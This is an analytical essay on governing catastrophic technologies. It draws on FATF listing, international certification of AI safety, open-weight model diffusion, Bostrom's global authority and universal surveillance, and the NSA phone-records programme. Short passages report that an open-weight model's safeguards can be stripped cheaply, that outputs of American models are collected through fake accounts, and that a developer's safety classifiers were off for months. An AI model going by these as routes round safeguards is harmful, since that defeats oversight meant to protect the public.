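The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its assessors check whether a country has adopted the right laws and whether they work in practice. FATF can put countries that do badly on one of two public lists.

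FATF's *grey list* (2026), the milder of its two lists, covers countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses by agreed dates and accept closer monitoring until they do. In June 2026 FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq and removed Algeria and Namibia, which had completed their action plans, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026). FATF asks its members to apply extra checks to transactions with countries on the black list and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures.

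FATF does not ask for extra checks on gray-listed countries, but regulators and banks often treat the listing as a warning. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026) encourages financial firms to consider the listed countries' risks when they assess customers and transactions. Thousands of these assessments make doing business with a listed country slower and more expensive. International Monetary Fund economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that gray-listing reduces a country's foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

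This is a graduated regime for states, in which the penalty grows if a country does not improve, and the country can leave the list if it does. It has much less influence over a country with little left to lose. North Korea, which most foreign banks already avoid, has been on the black list for more than a decade.

### Why compliance paid

In all three cases, most states had more to gain by complying than by cheating. They wanted civilian nuclear technology, refrigerants or access to foreign banks, and other members could withhold these. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that agreements enforced through trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

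The arrangements also had time to work, because members could usually observe something and a single cheat could do only limited harm. An AI model that anyone can download fits this pattern poorly.

| | What others can observe | What one cheat can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Large plants and kilograms of scarce material | Build a few bombs, usually after years of work |
| Montreal Protocol | Factories, shipments and gases in the atmosphere | Slow the ozone layer's recovery |
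| FATF lists | Laws, prosecutions and bank records | Launder money and finance some attacks |
| Downloadable AI models | Chips and data centres during training, but very little after release | Give a dangerous ability to people in every country |

AI most resembles the older cases during training, because training requires large numbers of specialized chips that only a few companies can make.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

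Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization to set minimum safety standards for civilian AI and certify the countries that meet them. It would check whether a country had adopted the standards in law and could enforce them. National regulators would still oversee the companies, which should reassure governments that fear foreign inspectors will steal their laboratories' secrets. A small country without its own experts could ask the organization to monitor companies on its behalf.

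The standards might require countries to license three things:

- models trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold
- companies that train such models
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips

Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and would not export advanced chips to those countries. International aviation already works similarly. A UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of countries that fall short.

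Certification could also require a country to adopt these trade restrictions itself. Punishing a rule-breaker usually takes political effort, and each government would rather leave it to the others. With this requirement, enforcement would be the default, and governments would have to make an effort to avoid it. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could unravel if a few large markets left.

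They also admit that software is harder to control than physical goods and that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over nuclear weapons. The existing nuclear powers all wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. With AI, the great powers may share an interest in keeping dangerous systems from terrorists and small states, but each also wants to stay ahead of its rivals. The proposal leaves out military AI because they expect progress there to be slower, so it would do little about a race between armed forces.

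*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a more demanding treaty. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit models, security and company governance above a compute threshold, and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The network would be closer to a global authority, though its powers would cover only the most advanced models.

### Three months behind and free to download

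An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can run or modify it. On 3 December 2026, the best was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it matched a score the best closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. He compared only public models, so the developers of the closed models may have reached these scores earlier in private. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in the first part of 2026.

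The lag is somewhat longer for cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for a later Chinese model. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. It also warns that nobody can reverse the release of a dangerous open-weight model.

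A restriction in one country may therefore be effective for only a few months. A November report by two Republican committee chairs in Congress (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) gives an example. In April, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Five months later, an American developer reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level. The committee chairs add that someone could remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

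Chinese open-weight models are also popular abroad:

- On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, Chinese models processed about 53 percent of the text in the week to 22 November, according to figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).
- On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Chinese open models made up 41 percent of downloads, as 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, reported.
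- South Korean developers built 49 percent of the models they released there between January and August on Chinese ones, up from about 1 percent in 2023. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, took the figures from South Korean newspapers.

Together, these figures show that any country that wanted to exclude Chinese models would have to remove them from a great many products. None of the figures measures all AI use, however, and OpenRouter probably attracts customers who care about price.

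Trade restrictions would also be hard to apply to AI models that companies use without importing goods or paying the developer, since customs officers would have nothing to stop and the developer would lose no sales. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with its guests and hosts. Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had neither contracted with nor paid any Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

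Governments could forbid companies to use uncertified models. Companies such as Airbnb would presumably comply, but criminals with downloaded copies would not. A ban could therefore push developers in countries that opt out to meet the standards if they wanted foreign customers, but it would do little to contain a model already in circulation. It would also be expensive, as DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months. Washington debated a ban on open models this year and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

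Certification might have more force in future, because developers that charge foreign customers have sales to lose. The House report notes that new licences for some Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The report also argues that much of China's progress comes from collecting the outputs of American models through fake accounts. If so, American developers could lengthen the lag by guarding access to their models more carefully.

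Chip control is the most promising part of the proposal because chips are physical, expensive and hard to copy. But it can only slow a country that already has enough chips to train a dangerous model. Certification could not contain the most capable open-weight models unless China joined, and China would join only if the standards seemed fair and the benefits exceeded what it gains by releasing its models openly.

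### What a global authority could do

A global authority would not have to make joining attractive. Bostrom calls the solution to the first-strike scenario "trivial" once such an authority exists. It would order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors wherever needed. It might keep an arsenal of its own in case someone secretly rebuilt theirs. In an AI race, it could order both sides to spend the extra year on safety, and neither would need to trust the other.

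A global authority could also compel a state that refuses to control its laboratories. A trade penalty only makes refusal expensive, and a government might accept the loss out of principle, pride or desperation. That possibility is a serious weakness in any voluntary scheme when a pathogen could kill billions. This is the strongest argument for a global authority, and no existing arrangement solves the problem.

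Bostrom's argument supports giving the authority only the power to settle disputes that would devastate civilization if left unresolved, such as wars between great powers and arms races in weapons of mass destruction. It would not need to run schools or set taxes. He also observes that one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would be enough for the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis. That would be a frightening way to get a global authority, and Bostrom presents it only as a theoretical possibility.

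A global authority could forbid the release of a dangerous model, but to recall copies that people had already downloaded, it would have to search their computers.

### A single point of failure

Bostrom himself lists several dangers of a global authority. It could reduce useful competition and diversity between states. It would be remote from the people it governed, who might see it as illegitimate, and it could become sluggish or drift away from the public interest. Above all, it would create a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, the new rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative, and people would have no other country to flee to or learn from.

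Suppose a global authority would cut the chance of disaster from 17 percent to 1 percent but carry a 5 percent chance of permanent tyranny. It would remove 16 percentage points of one risk and add 5 of another, so it is worth having only if the tyranny would be less than 3.2 times as bad as the disaster. Many people would consider permanent tyranny much worse than a catastrophe from which civilization could recover, and would reject the authority. If the disaster were human extinction, most would probably accept the authority.

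The risk of capture also accumulates. If an authority had a 1 percent chance of falling into the wrong hands each decade, the chance of this happening within 1,000 years would be 63 percent. Repeated exposure to a ruinous technology is intolerable for the same reason. Term limits, courts and divided powers could reduce the risk, but a body that can coerce every state might also be able to ignore them.

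Limiting a global authority to controlling only a few weapons would help, because anyone who seized it would gain fewer powers. But it would still need the power to overrule a nuclear-armed state, and whoever captured that power could use it for other purposes.

### Creating it in time

States have tried once to create something like a global authority. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and the talks failed. Bostrom notes that most of the Manhattan Project's scientists favoured international control but had little say by then. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

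Circumstances were unusually favourable for an agreement on nuclear weapons. Only one country had them, the bombing of two cities had just shown what they could do, and agreement depended mainly on two governments. Governments later kept large arsenals even though, by Bostrom's account, getting rid of most nuclear weapons could have saved more than $10 trillion.

He describes how slow such negotiations can be. Negotiators have to explain the danger, answer objections, agree on terms and build the institution. One reluctant country can hold up the rest for years, and by the time it is ready, another may have changed its mind. The world might have very little time between seeing a danger clearly and needing protection from it. It might even need protection before it sees the danger clearly, if people deny the danger or if experts cannot explain it without telling attackers what to do.

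A central body might also be weak by the time it exists. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) draws on the history of other international regimes and warns that a single organization can be slow and brittle. The stricter its rules, the harder it is to persuade countries to join. Negotiators could weaken the rules to attract more countries, but the authority might then lack the power to compel holdouts, which was the reason for creating it.

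Bostrom sees the delay as a reason to start early. But before a threat is visible, states have little reason to give up their independence, and a government that expects to win a race has a strong reason to keep it. A coalition of willing countries can begin with certification and chip controls without waiting for the rest, although this leaves the weakest-state problem unsolved for any hazard that needs no scarce ingredient.

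## What universal surveillance would have to achieve

Suppose every country agreed to do whatever it took to prevent mass destruction, or a global authority forced them to. If the weapon needed no scarce ingredient, the police would still have to find the few people preparing to use it among billions of others. Surveillance therefore has to pass the same tests as a graduated regime. Its operators must recognise a dangerous act, stop nearly every attempt, watch everyone, and adapt to a new method before somebody uses it.

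### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a hypothetical system of universal surveillance in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station reviews the feed and can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit.

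People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and both AI and people monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name deliberately, to remind readers of the other ways such a system could be used.

He does not claim to know what the system would cost. He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, watching everyone would take less than 1 percent of world output. For 8 billion people the bill would be $1.12 trillion. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output this year at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates, so the share is:

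$1.12 trillion / $126.3 trillion ≈ 0.9 percent

Adjusting for price differences between countries lowers the share to 0.5 percent. By the IMF's figures for 2018, the year before the paper appeared, the share was about 1.2 percent at market exchange rates and 0.8 percent with the adjustment.

The world could afford a system that costs $140 per person a year, since governments spend more than twice as much on their armed forces. But where the average income is $1,000 a year, the system would take 14 percent of it, so richer countries would have to pay for poorer ones. The budget is also tight, because 1.6 cents an hour per person has to cover the tag, data transmission, storage, AI analysis and the officers' wages.

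Bostrom thinks that at $140 per person the system would plausibly pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. Those savings depend on using the tags for everyday policing, which fits badly with his argument from vulnerability, because that argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns.

### Finding 8,000 people

If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, a world of 8 billion contains 8,000 such people. A detector that caught 99 percent of them and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 1,000 would find 7,920 of them, miss 80, and flag about 8 million innocent people. The next table shows how the result improves as false alarms become rarer.

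| Share of innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged per dangerous person found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | about 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | about 1 |

Bostrom expects that after nuclear explosions had ruined a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Keeping to that ratio would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000. Governments would then hold about 800,000 innocent people, less than a tenth of the world's current prison population.

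The estimate of one in a million is a guess. If the true figure were one in 100 million, only 80 dangerous people would exist, and a detector that caught 99 percent of them would probably miss one or none. But with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it would flag about 100,000 innocent people for each dangerous person it found.

These figures assume that the detector checks each person once, whereas a tag would monitor its wearer continuously. If it wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each day, the average person would trigger a false alarm about every three years. At ten minutes per alarm, about 170,000 officers on eight-hour shifts could handle the work, and most alarms would end in a short conversation.

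A second check reduces false alarms but adds misses. Suppose officers dismiss 99 percent of the innocent people the AI flags, but also 1 percent of the dangerous ones. Adding this check to the single-pass example cuts false alarms from 8 million to 80,000 and raises misses from 80 to 159.

In a note, Bostrom suggests showing an anonymous version of each suspicious feed to 100 random citizens and alerting the authorities if at least 10 percent of them think it warrants investigation. If each citizen has a 5 percent chance of suspecting an innocent person and a 30 percent chance of recognising a real plot, the authorities would receive only about 3 percent of innocent feeds and almost every feed that shows a plot. This assumes that the citizens err independently, but all 100 may miss a plot that looks exactly like somebody repairing a window.

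Reviewers also have to know what a dangerous act looks like, and for a bomb made of glass, metal and a battery, that is most of what someone needs to know to build one. Szilard could not warn his colleagues without telling them the secret, and the operators of a panopticon would have the same problem with their staff. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the chance that 170,000 officers include at least one such person is about 16 percent. Juries of random citizens would spread the secret to many more people.

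### When one miss is fatal

Surveillance that stopped 99 of every 100 attackers could contain a weapon that destroys part of a city, but not a pathogen that one person could release to kill billions. The same is true of a graduated regime, so surveillance has an advantage only if it is more reliable than other precautions or works where they can't.

| Share of 8,000 dangerous people stopped | Expected misses | Chance of no misses |
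|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | Practically zero |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99.9999% | 0.008 | 99% |

Surveillance would have to be about 99.99 percent reliable to bring the expected number of misses below one, and even then at least one miss would be more likely than not. These figures cover only the people who are dangerous now, and others would take their place.

To prevent an act, the tag has to record it, a person or a program has to recognise it, and the police have to arrive in time. If each of these steps works 99.9 percent of the time, about 24 of the 8,000 get through. Tags would also break, and a plotter could break one on purpose. If 99.9 percent of tags were working at any moment, 8 million people would be unwatched.

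Bostrom acknowledges that feasibility depends on how long the act takes, how visible it is, and how much it resembles things people should be free to do. Growing a pathogen might take weeks and some unusual equipment, which would give the police a reasonable chance to intervene, but someone who only has to connect a battery could finish before an officer opened the surveillance feed.

### Twelve success stories

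No government has built anything like the High-tech Panopticon, but the United States collected records of most Americans' phone calls for years. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members had access to classified files, describes the results in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014).

The National Security Agency (NSA) stored the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. Analysts started from a number they had reason to link to terrorism, then looked up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one starting number would lead to about a million others.

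Intelligence agencies listed 12 cases in which these records had contributed to a success. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board sorted them by what the records had done, counting some cases more than once:

| Use of the phone records | Cases |
|---|---|
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
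| Ranking leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

The one unknown suspect had sent money to a foreign terrorist group and was not planning an attack. The board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. It found no investigation of a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome.

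Officials often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, whom it already had good reason to watch, when an unknown person in the United States wrote to him for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. Zazi gave up the plan after learning that the authorities were watching him. The bulk phone records contributed only a number belonging to an accomplice whom the FBI already knew about.

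This is only moderate evidence against the High-tech Panopticon. Phone records show who called whom, while a camera worn around the neck would show somebody building a bomb. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board also accepted that a tool can be valuable without supplying the decisive clue. But the agencies chose these 12 cases themselves, and in nearly all of the seven where the bulk records added or confirmed details, the records only repeated what the FBI had learned by other means.

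Congress replaced the programme with a narrower one in 2015. Members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board who later reviewed the replacement said it had cost at least $100 million and concluded that it had not been worth it, but they thought a well-designed programme with fewer legal restrictions might succeed.

### What people stop reading and saying

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board expected bulk collection to discourage lawful speech, because journalists' sources, whistleblowers and members of controversial groups could no longer trust that their calls were confidential. The Board did not measure this effect, but others have tried. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism had dropped suddenly after the NSA's programmes became public in June 2013. In a 2013 survey of more than 500 American writers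 by the free-speech organisation PEN America, about one in six said they had avoided a subject because of surveillance.

Neither result is conclusive. Interest in terrorism may have fallen for other reasons, and writers who worry about surveillance may have been more likely to answer the survey. But these people were reacting to records held in a distant database, and a camera that filmed them reading would probably affect them more.

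Some of the speech that surveillance deters could matter for safety. Bostrom recommends better systems for whistleblowers, who may be the first to report a reckless laboratory. If the laboratory's employees believe officials can hear every conversation, those who distrust the officials may say nothing.

### What AI has changed

AI has greatly reduced the labor needed to examine large amounts of material. Anthropic used a model to search its contractors' 133 million unfiltered exchanges, which would have taken people about 1,000 working years at a minute per exchange. The model flagged only one transcript for roughly every 110,000 exchanges, but 95 percent of those it flagged came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. The text may well have looked dangerous, but the people who wrote it had harmless reasons. A camera has the same limitation, because it records what people do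 but not why.

Cameras have become very accurate at the narrower task of matching faces against photographs of people on a police watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police reported in 2025 that its live facial recognition had scanned about 3 million faces in a year and produced 10 false alerts, or one in 300,000. That is well below the rate needed to limit false alerts to a hundred innocent people per plotter. But a system looking for mass destruction would have to recognise an act it might never have seen before, by a person nobody suspected.

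Cheap analysis also does not guarantee that anyone will notice when a system stops working. Anthropic's classifiers were off for about 11 months.

### The case for building it early

Despite these problems, universal surveillance could help governments respond to an unforeseen danger when licences and bans could not. Regulators need a test for assigning a technology to a tier, and they cannot write one for a danger that nobody has thought of. If the warning lasts only hours or days and the ingredients are common household items, governments have no time to write new rules and no specialised material to withdraw from sale. If 8 billion people were already wearing tags, officials could program the software to detect the new danger and start watching for it everywhere on the same day.

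The first version of the new rule would probably be crude, because its designers would have few examples to work from. If it flagged one person in 100 each day, checking the 80 million daily alarms would take about 1.7 million officers. That is a huge number, but it is fewer than many countries' armies and police forces have combined. People might accept that for a few weeks to save several cities, while scientists worked on a better detector or a defence.

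Universal surveillance works only if officials learn of a dangerous method before somebody uses it. If the attacker is the first to discover the method, officials will not know what to look for until after the attack. They could then stop later bombers, but not recall a pathogen already spreading.

The system is useful in an emergency because officials can quickly set every tag to look for a new weapon. The same speed makes it dangerous, because they can also set the tags to look for a banned book or the organisers of a strike.

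### A system on standby

Bostrom suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He accepts that even an idle system might make oppression more likely. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in people's homes that officials may switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the rule for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would remain if worse people came to power.

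An idle system may also fail when people need it. Nobody can tell how many plotters it would miss, or how many innocent people it would flag, without testing it on a large population. Regular testing would therefore require some of the surveillance that the standby option is meant to avoid.

The phone programme shows how long an emergency measure can last. It grew out of the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and at first the president reauthorized it every 30 to 45 days. A secret court took over in 2006 and renewed it about every 90 days. The public learned of it only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked classified documents. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the law the court relied on did not authorize the programme. The board found no significant intentional misuse, though, and attributed rule violations to the programme's complexity and size.

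The same history gives some support to Bostrom's reply. He argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a worse one that a government would rush through in a crisis. American officials started collecting phone records in a crisis, and court supervision came more than four years later.

One safeguard he proposes is "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must agree before the system operates, and each official sees only the information needed for the task. Suppose five bodies each hold a key. Each has a 10 percent chance of approving an abusive request and a 90 percent chance of approving a genuine emergency request quickly enough.

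| Keys needed | Chance that abuse succeeds | Chance that a real emergency gets approval |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 0.001% | 59% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99% |

Requiring all five would prevent nearly all abuse but would block the system in two of every five emergencies. Requiring three of five is a better compromise, but only if the bodies are independent. If one leader appoints all of them, the chance of abuse may be close to 10 percent under either rule. The secret court was supposed to be an independent check on the phone programme, but it normally heard only the government's side. Former judges told the board that hearing opposing views would have greatly helped them decide whether to approve new programmes.

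Nielsen would like to see people explore surveillance that preserves freedom, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". He is encouraged that past surveillance systems neglected some obvious protections. They had little outside oversight, rarely divided the work among groups with different motives, and often faced no effective competition. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done with the information they hold. But he has not designed such a system, and companies cannot arrest anyone, so their conduct is weak evidence of how a state would behave.

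### Watching only the top tier

Monitoring can also be tiered, so that officials closely watch only the people, equipment and places in a high tier. Bostrom mentions several versions in his notes and conclusion. Governments could require only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" to wear tags, bar people under weak suspicion from dangerous equipment instead of imprisoning them, or monitor scientists inside certain laboratories. The table compares universal monitoring with two narrower designs, using invented sizes for the smaller groups.

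| Who wears a tag | People | False alarms at 1 in 1,000 | Yearly cost at $140 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8 billion | 8 million | $1.12 trillion |
| People on a list of suspects | 8 million | 8,000 | $1.12 billion |
| People with access to the most dangerous laboratories and machines | 100,000 | 100 | $14 million |

Governments could spend a hundred times as much per person on the smallest group and still pay only $1.4 billion a year. Officers could investigate every alarm properly. The people they watched would also have chosen the work knowing the conditions, unlike people whom officials put on a list.

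A more basic weakness of a suspect list is that officials must already know roughly who is dangerous. Even a list that included 90 percent of the 8,000 would leave 800 unmonitored. The Zazi case shows that watching known suspects can lead to unknown ones, but only if the two are in contact. A person who works alone may never contact anybody on the list.

Monitoring equipment can expose a threat from somebody with no criminal record. For example, a DNA synthesis machine that reported every sequence it made would reveal a dangerous order no matter who placed it. Wrongly barring someone from equipment also does much less harm than wrongly imprisoning them, so governments could bar people on weaker evidence. Neither monitoring equipment nor restricting access to it helps against a weapon made from household materials, because no particular machine or workplace would distinguish its makers from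 everyone else.

Graduated monitoring should also end when a hazard moves to a lower tier. The phone programme suggests that a renewal date is not enough, since the court kept approving new orders. Legislators could require officials to show that the monitoring works before each renewal. Real plots are so rare that officials would usually have no detected plots to cite as evidence. Auditors could instead send people to attempt forbidden purchases or experiments and count how many attempts the monitors caught, much as GAO's investigators did with radioactive sources.
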